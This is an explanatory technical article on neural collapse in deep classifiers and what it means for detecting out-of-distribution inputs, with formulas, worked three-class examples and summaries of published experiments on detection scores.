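# Neural collapse and its consequences for detecting novel inputs

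## What neural collapse is and how novel inputs are detected

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears in neural network classifiers when they are trained for a long time. A classifier turns each input, such as a photograph, into a vector of numbers and computes its prediction from that vector. Late in training, the vectors for all training examples of the same class become nearly identical, and the averages of the different classes end up equally far apart. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described and named the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*.

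Novel inputs, also called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, come from outside the training distribution and usually belong to a class that the training data did not contain. Many detectors use the same vectors that neural collapse rearranges, so collapse should affect detection, but studies disagree about whether it helps or hurts. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that detection got worse with a loss term that forces classes to be compact, and improved with a method whose normalization step causes early collapse.

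A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will label a photograph of an eleventh kind as one of the ten, often with high probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its predicted class had an average probability of 91%. They give the example of a medical system that keeps issuing confident diagnoses in cases it should pass to a human. A system that recognized unfamiliar inputs could abstain or ask for help.

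### Features, logits and the loss

For an input $x$, the features $h(x)$ are the vector of $d$ numbers that the network computes just before its last linear layer. That layer holds one weight vector $w_c$ and one constant $b_c$ for each of the $C$ classes, and it produces one number per class, the logit:

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h(x) + b_c .$$

The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. The usual loss for a training example of class $y$ is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, and training lowers its average over the training set.

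Since $p_y$ stays below 1 for any finite logits, this loss never reaches zero. Even when a network classifies every training example correctly, raising the correct logit further above the rest still reduces the loss. Training therefore keeps changing the features long after the network has stopped making mistakes on the training set.

### The 2020 experiments

Papyan, Han and Donoho called this last stretch the terminal phase of training. It begins at the epoch (one pass through the training data) when the training error first reaches zero. After that, the error stays effectively at zero while the loss continues to fall. In practice, they placed the start of this phase where training accuracy reached 99.9%, or 99.6% for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

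Their experiments covered 453 fully trained models, using three standard image architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven standard datasets ranging from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet. They trained the models well into the terminal phase and, during training, measured how tightly the features of the training examples clustered around their class means, how the means were positioned relative to one another, and how the last layer's weight vectors were positioned relative to the means. Four tendencies, now labeled NC1 to NC4 in the literature, appeared across the architectures and datasets.

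Neural collapse does not require cross-entropy loss. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) note in *NECO* that later work observed the same pattern under a squared-error loss. The start of the terminal phase is not a sharp boundary either. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) found the trend early in the training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Kim and Yoon (2026) point out in *MahaVar* that practitioners rarely reach perfect collapse, because finite data and ordinary training schedules do not meet its strict conditions. Most working classifiers are therefore only partly collapsed, and one needs a way to measure the degree of collapse.

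### The four parts, with their measures

Let $h_{i,c}$ be the features of the $i$-th training example of class $c$, $\mu_c$ the mean of that class, and $\mu_G$ the global mean. Two matrices describe how the features spread, the first within classes and the second between them:

$$S_W = \mathrm{Avg}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad S_B = \mathrm{Avg}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top .$$

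NC1 is the vanishing of the within-class spread: $S_W \to 0$. The raw size of $S_W$ makes a poor yardstick, since doubling every feature vector would quadruple it without changing anything about how well the classes separate. The standard measure therefore divides out the between-class spread:

$$\text{NC1 value} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}\left(S_W S_B^{+}\right)}{C}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $S_B^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $S_B$. $S_B$ has no ordinary inverse because the $C$ centred class means span at most $C-1$ directions of a feature space that usually has hundreds. The pseudo-inverse inverts $S_B$ along those directions and is zero along the others. Ben Ammar and colleagues interpret the result as an inverse signal-to-noise ratio, with lower values indicating more collapse.

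Some papers leave out the division by $C$. The 2020 paper divides by $C$ where it plots the measure but not in its discussion. The two versions differ by a factor of 10 for a ten-class network and 1,000 for an ImageNet network, so comparing NC1 values between papers requires checking which version each one used.

NC2 concerns the class means. Once centred, they approach equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches the same value:

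$$\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_G)\cdot(\mu_{c'}-\mu_G)}{\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|\,\|\mu_{c'}-\mu_G\|} \to -\frac{1}{C-1} \quad (c \neq c').$$

A cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ is the lowest that all pairs of $C$ vectors can share. If the vectors have length 1 and pairwise cosine $q$, the squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)q$. A squared length cannot be negative, so $q$ cannot be below $-1/(C-1)$. The arrangement that attains this bound is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short. The cosine is about $-0.11$ with ten classes and about $-0.001$ with a thousand, so the means of a large classifier are nearly at right angles to each other. Two numbers measure how far the means are from a simplex, and both go to zero: the standard deviation of the centred means' lengths divided by their average length, and the average absolute difference between the cosines and $-1/(C-1)$.

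A simplex of $C$ vectors needs at least $C-1$ dimensions, and some networks have fewer. Kim and Yoon give the example of ViT-B, a transformer with 768 feature dimensions, which is too few to form a complete simplex for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

NC3 is the alignment of the last layer with the means. Up to a common scale, each class's weight vector comes to equal its centred class mean:

$$\frac{w_c}{\|w_c\|} - \frac{\mu_c-\mu_G}{\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|} \to 0 .$$

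NC4 is the simplification of the decision rule. The class with the largest logit becomes the class with the nearest mean:

$$\arg\max_c\,(w_c\cdot h + b_c) \;\to\; \arg\min_c \|h-\mu_c\| .$$

NC4 follows from NC2 and NC3 when the global mean is at the origin and the biases are equal. The squared distance from $h$ to a class mean is $\|h-\mu_c\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2\,h\cdot\mu_c + \|\mu_c\|^2$. The first term is the same for every class and, by NC2, so is the last. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest inner product $h\cdot\mu_c$, and by NC3 that class also has the largest logit.

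### A three-class example

Take three classes and a three-dimensional feature space, with class means

$$\mu_1 = (1,\,0,\,0), \quad \mu_2 = (-\tfrac12,\;0.866,\;0), \quad \mu_3 = (-\tfrac12,\,-0.866,\;0),$$

where 0.866 stands for $\sqrt3/2$. The three sum to zero, so the global mean is the origin and there is nothing to centre. Each has length 1. The inner product of the first with either of the others is $-1/2$, and that of the second and third is $1/4 - 3/4 = -1/2$. This is $-1/(C-1)$ for $C=3$, and the means form a simplex: three spokes at 120 degrees to one another, lying flat in the plane of the first two coordinates.

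That plane is the class subspace, the span of the centred class means. The third direction lies outside it. None of these means has a component along that direction, and under NC3 no weight vector does either, so the third coordinate of a feature vector has no effect on the logits. In a realistic network, far more directions lie outside the class subspace than inside it. With ten classes and 512 features, for example, nine directions are inside and 503 are outside.

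The NC1 value in this example is $\mathrm{Tr}(S_W S_B^{+})/3$. The class means give a diagonal $S_B$ with entries $(1/2,\,1/2,\,0)$, so its pseudo-inverse $S_B^{+}$ has entries $(2,\,2,\,0)$. Suppose each class has four training examples, two displaced from the class mean by $+0.6$ and $-0.6$ along the first axis and two by the same amounts along the second. The within-class variance along each of these axes is $(0.36+0.36)/4 = 0.18$. Hence $\mathrm{Tr}(S_W S_B^{+}) = 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72$, and the NC1 value is $0.72/3 = 0.24$. Reducing the displacements tenfold, to 0.06, reduces the NC1 value a hundredfold, to 0.0024, because NC1 depends on squared distances.

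NC1 does not measure spread outside the class subspace. In the loose set, for example, we can add 0.6 to the third coordinate of the two examples displaced along the first axis and subtract 0.6 from that of the other two. This scatters the classes more, but NC1 remains 0.24 because $S_B^{+}$ is zero in the third direction.

The vertical scatter does count in a different measure, the within-class share of the total variance, $\mathrm{Tr}(S_W)/\mathrm{Tr}(S_T)$, where $S_T = S_W + S_B$. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) use this measure to compare layers of a network in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, and they treat any value under 0.2 as suppressed variability. The share is $0.36/1.36$, or 0.26, on the flat loose set, 0.42 with the added vertical scatter, and 0.0036 on the tight set. "NC1" can therefore refer in different papers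 to quantities that respond differently to the same change in the features.

### Detection as a threshold on a score

A detector of novel inputs computes a detection score $s(x)$ for each input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. If higher scores mean more familiar inputs, the detector accepts $x$ when $s(x) \ge \tau$ and otherwise flags it as novel. Engineers usually choose $\tau$ using only in-distribution data, meaning fresh inputs from the same distribution as the training data, so that the detector accepts a large fixed share of them. Detectors differ in their choice of $s$.

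The maximum softmax probability, $\max_c p_c$, is the oldest of the common scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline. Their figure of 91% for noise shows that the probability is misleading if taken literally, but it still tends to be lower for novel inputs than for familiar ones, and detection needs only that difference. Their CIFAR-10 network reached an AUROC of 95% (chance is 50%) in distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, and their digit network reached 85% in distinguishing digits from letters in various typefaces.

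The maximum logit, $\max_c z_c$, is computed without the softmax. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) proposed it for tasks with many classes, arguing that unnormalized logits do not depend on how many classes share the probability. However, *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) holds that a softmax score with an adjustable temperature generally separates familiar and novel inputs better.

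The energy score combines all the logits:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c} .$$

Familiar inputs have low energy, so detectors use $-E(x)$, a smoothed version of the maximum logit, as their score. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced this use of energy and showed that the logarithm of the baseline score, the maximum softmax probability, equals $E(x) + \max_c z_c$. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high maximum logit, so the two terms partly cancel, which makes familiar and novel inputs harder to tell apart. For example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a photograph of a house number had maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

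Other scores bypass the logits and work on the features directly. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class mean in units of the within-class spread:

$$s(x) = -\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c),$$

with $\Sigma$ the within-class covariance pooled over all classes, which for classes of equal size is just $S_W$. As collapse proceeds $\Sigma$ shrinks toward zero, and at the limit its inverse does not exist. A close relative, the Gaussian density score, fits a separate Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and takes the density of their mixture at $h(x)$; Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, made it the centre of a simple detector. The nearest-neighbour score assumes no particular shape for the classes. It is the distance from $h(x)$ to the $k$-th nearest training feature, as *Revisiting Energy-Based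 Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) summarizes it, with the sign reversed so that higher means more familiar.

Last, the feature norm is the length $\|h(x)\|$. Novel inputs often have shorter feature vectors, and Liu and Qin propose collapse as the explanation. Training features have to spread outward from the origin to form a simplex, but nothing in training pushes novel features to do the same. *BootOOD* (2025) adds that collapse makes feature norms consistent across classes, which should make it easier to set a single threshold on the norm.

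The three-class example shows how far these scores can part company. Suppose the classes have collapsed completely, and let the weight vectors be $w_c = 5\mu_c$ with no biases. The distance to the nearest training feature is then the distance to the nearest class mean. Four feature vectors give the following:

| Features | Max. softmax probability | Max. logit | Negative energy | Distance to nearest training feature | Feature norm |
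|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), a training example | 0.999 | 5.0 | 5.00 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0, 0), same direction but shorter | 0.955 | 2.5 | 2.55 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 1), off the plane above class 1 | 0.999 | 5.0 | 5.00 | 1 | 1.41 |
| (0, 0, 1), off the plane above the origin | 0.333 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1 |

Halving the length of the vector hardly changes the softmax probability but halves the maximum logit. The vector above class 1 has the same logits as a perfect training example, so no score computed from logits can flag it, and by feature norm it looks more familiar than the training data. Only the distance detects it. The vector in the last row has the norm of a training example but the minimum softmax probability, so the logits flag it and the norm does not. This arithmetic doesn't show where the features of real novel inputs fall, which has to be measured.

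### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor summary of a detector's performance because, when novel inputs are rare, a detector that accepts every input still has high accuracy. Researchers therefore report two other numbers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores as more familiar than a random novel one. Suppose three in-distribution inputs score 5, 4 and 3, and two novel inputs score 3.5 and 1. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 83%. An uninformative score gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. Calculating AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

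FPR95, by contrast, describes a detector at a single threshold. It is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better, and an uninformative score gets about 95%. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts novel inputs as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the novel ones. AUROC is the same under either convention.

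FPR95 and AUROC can rank detectors differently, so a claim that one detector beats another should name the metric. Liu and colleagues compared energy with the maximum softmax probability on a CIFAR-10 network, using six sets of novel images. On average, energy cut FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On images of house numbers, energy improved FPR95 from 48.5% to 35.6% but slightly worsened AUROC, from 91.9% to 91.0%.

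A detection result should also specify which novel data was used. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, separates near novel inputs, which differ from the training data only in what they depict, from far ones, which also differ in style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues use two near sets, Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which has photographs in the same format from 100 other classes. Their far sets are handwritten digits, house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenes. They removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scenes because their content overlapped with CIFAR's. They count a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution if the network has a class for dogs.

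Near sets are harder to detect than far ones. With a CIFAR-10 network and the entropy of the softmax probabilities as the score, Mukhoti and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 94.4% against house numbers and 89.4% against CIFAR-100, averaged over 25 runs. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not sort novel sets into near and far by content, so they sorted them by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore means "hard for current methods", and results there are not quite comparable with those on CIFAR.

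### Neural collapse and feature collapse

Feature collapse sounds similar to neural collapse but comes from a different line of work. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term to describe a network that maps novel inputs to the same features as in-distribution ones. When this happens, novel inputs can't be detected from those features (*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2021). In the example above, no score in the table can detect a novel input whose features are exactly $(1, 0, 0)$.

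Their toy case shows how an accurate classifier can treat a novel input like a familiar one. Each input is two numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the label is the sign of the first number, apart from a little noise. The best possible classifier ignores the second number, so it treats $(1, 1000)$, which is far from anything in training, exactly like $(1, 0)$. Whether this is a fault depends on what the second number represents, and can't be determined from the training labels. An extreme medical reading should raise an alarm, but the surface temperature of a distant planet may well be irrelevant.

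The remedy that this literature favours is to require that distances in feature space keep some proportion to distances between inputs:

$$L_1\, d(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\| \;\le\; L_2\, d(x_1,x_2), \qquad L_1, L_2 > 0 .$$

The lower bound prevents the network from mapping distinct inputs to one point, and the upper bound keeps the features from changing abruptly. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, tested the idea with models that place a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, on top of a network's features. Without the constraint, one such model classified CIFAR-10 images with 93.6% accuracy but distinguished them from house numbers with an AUROC of only 49.8%, no better than chance. With the constraint, the AUROC was 95.9%.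 A second model's AUROC was 87.6% without the constraint and 95.8% with it. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the constraint, because the unconstrained models used a VGG-19 network and the constrained ones used a wide residual network.

The formulas for neural collapse, NC1 to NC4, contain only training examples, so they do not cover new inputs, even from the same distribution. In an interview with AIhub, *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), the discoverers said that they also see collapse on test data, but at a much slower rate. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as a failure of test collapse. This matters for detection because the familiar inputs that a detector has to accept are test inputs, which may still be spread out.

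Jimenez and Katzfuss understandably call the two phenomena closely related but distinct. They define feature collapse broadly, as distinct inputs having identical features, which makes complete neural collapse a case of it. Two different photographs of cats end up at one point, and the lower bound above fails for that pair. When choosing a layer, they use the within-class share of variance as a stand-in for feature collapse. This is a reasonable heuristic, but they compute the share from training examples, so it doesn't directly show where the network maps novel inputs.

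How tightly a network clusters its training data does not determine where it places novel inputs. A three-class network could collapse its training data perfectly onto $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $\mu_3$ and still map every novel input to $(0, 0, 1)$, where a distance score would detect all of them. Another network could keep its classes as loose as the first set of points in the example, with an NC1 value of 0.24, and place novel inputs among them.

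## What theory says collapse discards and what it leaves open

The case against neural collapse starts from what the features lose. Under exact collapse, every training example of class $c$ has the same features, $\mu_c$, so the features depend on the input $x$ only through its label $y$. For an input drawn at random from the training set,

$$I(x;\,h(x)) = H(y) \le \log_2 C ,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that the features reveal about the input, and $H(y)$ is the entropy of the label. With ten equally common classes the limit is 3.3 bits. Identifying one image among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set takes 15.6 bits. The missing 12.3 bits cover everything that distinguishes one photograph of a cat from another, such as breed, pose and background.

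Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, apply this argument to detection. They argue that cross-entropy training sacrifices information about individual inputs to keep information about classes, which is likely to cause problems for any task that needs more than the class. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, connect the vanishing spread with information bottleneck theory, the hypothesis that networks keep only the information they need to predict the label.

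Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran give an example in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. Suppose a network learns to sort ten types of image into two groups of five, animals and objects, and maps every image, including new ones, to one of two points. A classifier using those features can identify the ten types with at most 20% accuracy, because within each group it can only guess among five. A novel class is much like these hidden types, because no training label distinguished it.

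They also ran a version of this experiment, in which they trained networks on two-group versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, saved them at several stages, and fine-tuned each saved network on the finer classes. The more collapsed the starting network, the lower its final accuracy. But the more collapsed networks had generally also trained for longer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of collapse.

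The limit of $\log_2 C$ bits holds only for exact collapse. If a network maps two cat images to points a millionth apart, their features still differ, and a sensitive enough score could use the difference. The limit also covers only training inputs. The features of a novel input can differ from all $C$ class means, and a detector only has to detect that difference.

### Why the loss favours collapse

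Exact collapse would be a curiosity if training did not move networks towards it. Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, proved that collapse is the only way to minimize the cross-entropy once the features have a maximum length. Suppose the classes are equally large, the last layer has no biases, the feature space has at least $C-1$ dimensions, and no feature vector is longer than $\rho$. Then the average loss satisfies

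$$\mathcal{L} \;\ge\; \log\left(1+(C-1)\exp\left(-\rho\,\frac{\sqrt{C}}{C-1}\,\|W\|_F\right)\right),$$

where $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared last-layer weights. Equality holds if and only if all examples of a class share the same features, these $C$ points form a simplex of radius $\rho$ around the origin, and each weight vector is the same positive multiple of its class's point.

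A short derivation shows where each condition comes from. For an example of class $y$, let $m = z_y - \bar z$ be the margin of the correct logit over the average logit. For a given margin, the loss is lowest when all the wrong logits are equal, so it is at least

$$\log\left(1+(C-1)\,e^{-\frac{C}{C-1}m}\right).$$

This expression is convex in $m$, so its average over the training set is at least its value at the average margin. Without biases, the margin is $h\cdot(w_y-\bar w)$, where $\bar w$ is the mean weight vector, and it is at most $\rho\,\|w_y-\bar w\|$. If the classes are equally large, the average of $\|w_y-\bar w\|$ over the training set is at most $\|W\|_F/\sqrt{C}$. Substituting the resulting limit on the average margin gives the bound.

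Equality requires every feature vector to have the full length $\rho$ and point along $w_y-\bar w$. All examples of a class then have the same features (NC1), and these align with the weights (NC3). Equality also requires the weight vectors to have equal lengths and sum to zero, and the wrong logits to all be equal. These three conditions together produce the simplex (NC2).

The three-class example, with $w_c = 5\mu_c$ and $\rho = 1$, attains the bound of 0.0011. Rotating a training feature by 30 degrees within the plane of the class means raises its loss twelvefold, to 0.0133. Tilting it out of the plane, to $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$, raises the loss to 0.0049, because with the length capped at 1, a nonzero third coordinate forces the first to shrink. Without a maximum length, the third coordinate would not affect the loss, because $(1, 0, 0.6)$ has the same logits as $(1, 0, 0)$. Spread outside the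 class subspace therefore disappears only if something limits the length of the features. In practice, normalization layers often do this, as does weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

Real networks approach the bound without reaching it. Graf and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to a loss of 0.000248, against a theoretical minimum of 0.000076, and five times as many training steps lowered it only to 0.000227. They also point out that many ResNets end in a step that sets negative features to zero. Class means with no negative coordinates can be at most 90 degrees apart, but a simplex with ten classes requires a slightly wider angle, with a cosine of $-0.11$. This rules out only the theorem's simplex, which is centred on the origin. The networks can still satisfy NC2, because it centres the means first, and perpendicular means of equal length form a simplex once centred.

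Whether neural collapse emerges also depends on the optimizer. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained small ResNet and VGG networks more than 3,900 times on three image datasets. They use the fact that under NC2 and NC3 the weight vectors must sum to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy always sums to zero across the classes, so under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) only weight decay changes the sum of the weight vectors, shrinking it exponentially. AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from its rescaled gradient steps, leaves the sum large.

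For a ResNet trained on small pictures of clothing, the reported final NC1 value was 0.05 with SGD and 0.20 with AdamW. Even the AdamW value was 97% lower than at the start of training. A network can therefore lose most of its within-class spread, and with it much of the information at issue in the information-loss argument, without approaching the full geometry of collapse.

### Where a novel input lands

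Most of the theory explaining collapse simplifies the problem by leaving out the inputs, on the grounds that a very large network can give its training examples almost any features. In *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) removed the network below the last layer and treated the training examples' feature vectors as parameters to be optimized by gradient descent. With a squared-error loss and a starting point near the origin, these vectors collapsed as features do in real networks.

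Zhu and colleagues analysed the same model with cross-entropy and weight decay. They proved that its only global minima are simplexes and that every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle with a downhill direction, so any method that escapes such saddles ends in collapse. They applied this result by fixing the last layer of a ResNet-18 as a simplex from the start and cutting the feature dimension to the number of classes, which saved over 20% of the memory without loss of accuracy.

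The unconstrained features model has no map from inputs to features, so it makes no prediction about inputs outside the training set. Mixon and colleagues write that their feature maps have "no hope of generalizing to a test set". *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) restores the map for shallow networks, and *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) restores it for deep ones, but neural collapse is still a property of the training features.

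Two novel inputs in the three-class example show what this means for detection. Input A has the features $(0.05, 0.05, 0.6)$, mostly in the direction that the class means do not use. Input B has the features $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$, right beside the mean of class 1. The weights are again $w_c = 5\mu_c$:

| Input | Max. softmax probability | Max. logit | Negative energy | Distance to nearest class mean | Feature norm |
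|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example of class 1 | 0.999 | 5.0 | 5.00 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0.415 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.997 | 4.5 | 4.50 | 0.14 | 0.91 |

Every score in the table separates A from the training data by a wide margin. B differs only slightly from a training example, and whether a detector can use that difference depends on how far familiar test inputs lie from their class means. If familiar inputs typically lie 0.2 away, B looks more familiar than most of them. Collapse of the training data is compatible with both A and B.

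B has counterparts in real networks. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 and tested it on dogs. The network classified the three known classes with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 53.7%. A network can learn to tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning anything that separates cats from dogs. They don't report how collapsed the network was, so a less collapsed network might have confused the two animals just as badly.

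Ben Ammar and colleagues expect something closer to A, with novel inputs at right angles to the class means. This is an empirical claim that the theory of collapse on training data neither implies nor rules out.

### Collapse on training data and on test data

Gradient descent can pull every training example onto its class mean because the loss has a term for each one, but the loss has no term for new inputs. Hui and colleagues therefore define collapse separately for new inputs from the training distribution. In weak test collapse, the network maps every new input to one of $C$ points, though possibly the wrong one. Strong test collapse also requires that point to be the one for the input's most probable class.

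They argue that strong test collapse is unachievable. By their definition it would have to occur for training sets of any size, so a network trained on ten examples would yield the best possible classifier. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, because one can add layers that replace a network's features with a code for the predicted class. But they consider it unlikely in an ordinary network, which would have to map a continuous range of images to a handful of points.

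Their experiments support this. They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero, and measured within-class variance relative to between-class variance. In every setting, this measure stayed well above its training-set value on the test set and did not become negligible there. They then varied the number of CIFAR-10 images used to train a ResNet-18 from 12,500 to 50,000. Training on more images left the test features more tightly clustered and the training features less tightly clustered.

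The difference in spread between training and test features can mislead the Mahalanobis score, which divides squared distances by variances usually estimated from training features. Suppose collapse has reduced the training variance along one direction to 0.000001, and a familiar test image lies 0.02 from its class mean along that direction. Its score is $0.02^2/0.000001 = 400$. A novel input that lies 1 from the mean, along a direction with variance 0.01, scores $1^2/0.01 = 100$. The detector therefore ranks the novel input as more familiar, although it is fifty times as far from the mean in ordinary distance. Estimating the variances from held-out images would help. If the held-out variance along the first direction were 0.0004, the familiar image would score 1.

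An experiment by Li and colleagues fits this account. They modelled the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50 with one Gaussian per class, as the Mahalanobis score does, and gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. The model fitted the familiar data less and less well, while detection steadily improved. The training covariance evidently weighted the directions wrongly for this task, but the experiment doesn't show that the gap between training and test features was the reason. The Mahalanobis score does work in some settings. Haas and colleagues list AUROCs of 99.1% against house numbers and 90.5% against CIFAR-100 for a version of it on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10.

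### The familiarity hypothesis

The information-loss argument assumes that a detector needs features that represent what is new about an input. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) instead proposes that successful detectors, such as those that use the maximum logit as a score, work mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of novel ones.

Suppose each coordinate of the feature vector is positive when a particular visual pattern is present and zero otherwise. A class's logit is a weighted sum of these coordinates. An object of an unknown class contains fewer of the patterns that count in favour of any known class, so all its logits stay low, even if no feature responds to what makes the object new.

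Dietterich and Guyer counted active features in a network trained on six of the CIFAR-10 classes. Images of those classes had about ten features with a response above 1, and images of the other four classes had about six. To test whether the missing responses were to the object or its background, they used photographs with outlined objects. They trained on eight object classes and held out seven as novel. They then blurred only the object in each photograph of a known class and recorded which features changed. Using these changes, they sorted the features by whether each responds to the object and whether it raises or lowers the logit for the object's class.

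Across 857 images of novel classes, the features that respond to a known object and raise its logit accounted for virtually all of the variation in the score. In the image with the lowest maximum logit, weaker responses from these features lowered the logit by 6.2, and all other features together lowered it by about 1.3.

Three predictions also held up:

- The maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis score, which uses one set of weights for all classes instead of the features relevant to each. With six known and four novel CIFAR-10 classes, the AUROCs were 88.3% and 59.7%. On a small subset of ImageNet they were 81.4% and 45.4%.
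- Hiding a known object should make it look novel. Blurring the known objects reduced the AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%.
- Training on additional classes should help, because it produces more specific features. With ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100, adding the other 80 classes to the training data raised the AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%.

The Mahalanobis comparison is the weakest of these, because misleading covariances would produce the same result. Its AUROC of 45.4% is below chance, as would happen if the score often reversed the order of familiar and novel inputs, like in the calculation above. The blurring experiments are more direct evidence.

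If the hypothesis is right, losing within-class detail need not damage detection, and collapse might even improve it. Dietterich and Guyer show plots in which training has moved the known classes away from the centre of feature space while novel classes mostly remain there. Moving the known classes further out and tightening them would widen the gap. This would only help detect novel inputs that lack the familiar patterns, so a dog that activates the features for cats is still in the position of input B.

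*From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this problem the "familiarity trap", in which networks confidently mistake novel categories for the known ones they closely resemble. Dietterich and Guyer themselves describe another failure, in which an image contains both a known object and a novel one, and the novel one goes unnoticed because the known object produces a high logit. They suggest locating the objects first and scoring each separately.

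Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, accept the hypothesis as a description of existing detectors but not as a sufficient basis for detection. Familiarity scores, they argue, consistently miss anomalies that consist of patterns the network does not represent. Their remedy is a second score that looks for the unrepresented part of the input directly. They use a B-cos network, a type of network whose whole computation on a given input $x$ reduces to a single linear map $\theta(x)$, which tends to line up with the parts of the input that produced the output. The novelty score is

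$$1-\cos\angle\big(\theta(x),\,x\big),$$

and it is high when much of the input played no part in the computation. They add it to a nearest-neighbour distance between features.

The combination raised the AUROC over the strongest earlier method tested, from 89.4% to 91.1% on a test pairing each CIFAR-10 class with its closest CIFAR-100 class, and from 86.4% to 89.3% on defects in manufactured goods. On car models it was slightly worse, at 90.5% against 90.8%. The paper reports up to 40% fewer missed anomalies on difficult benchmarks.

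These gains are modest, but the method shows a way to avoid the information loss. The novelty score compares the network's computation with the input or an early layer, where the discarded detail still exists. In a preliminary experiment with a small network and 1,000 handwritten digits, Hui and colleagues likewise found that the last hidden layer collapsed earliest and most, while the first layer collapsed least.

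### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues, who ran the experiment with dogs, object to detecting novel inputs with a classifier trained only on known classes. They argue that a detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution. Feature-based scores instead measure whether the input's features are far from those of the training data, and logit-based scores measure whether the network is unsure which known label to assign. Either kind of score can give the wrong answer for reasons that better scoring cannot fix.

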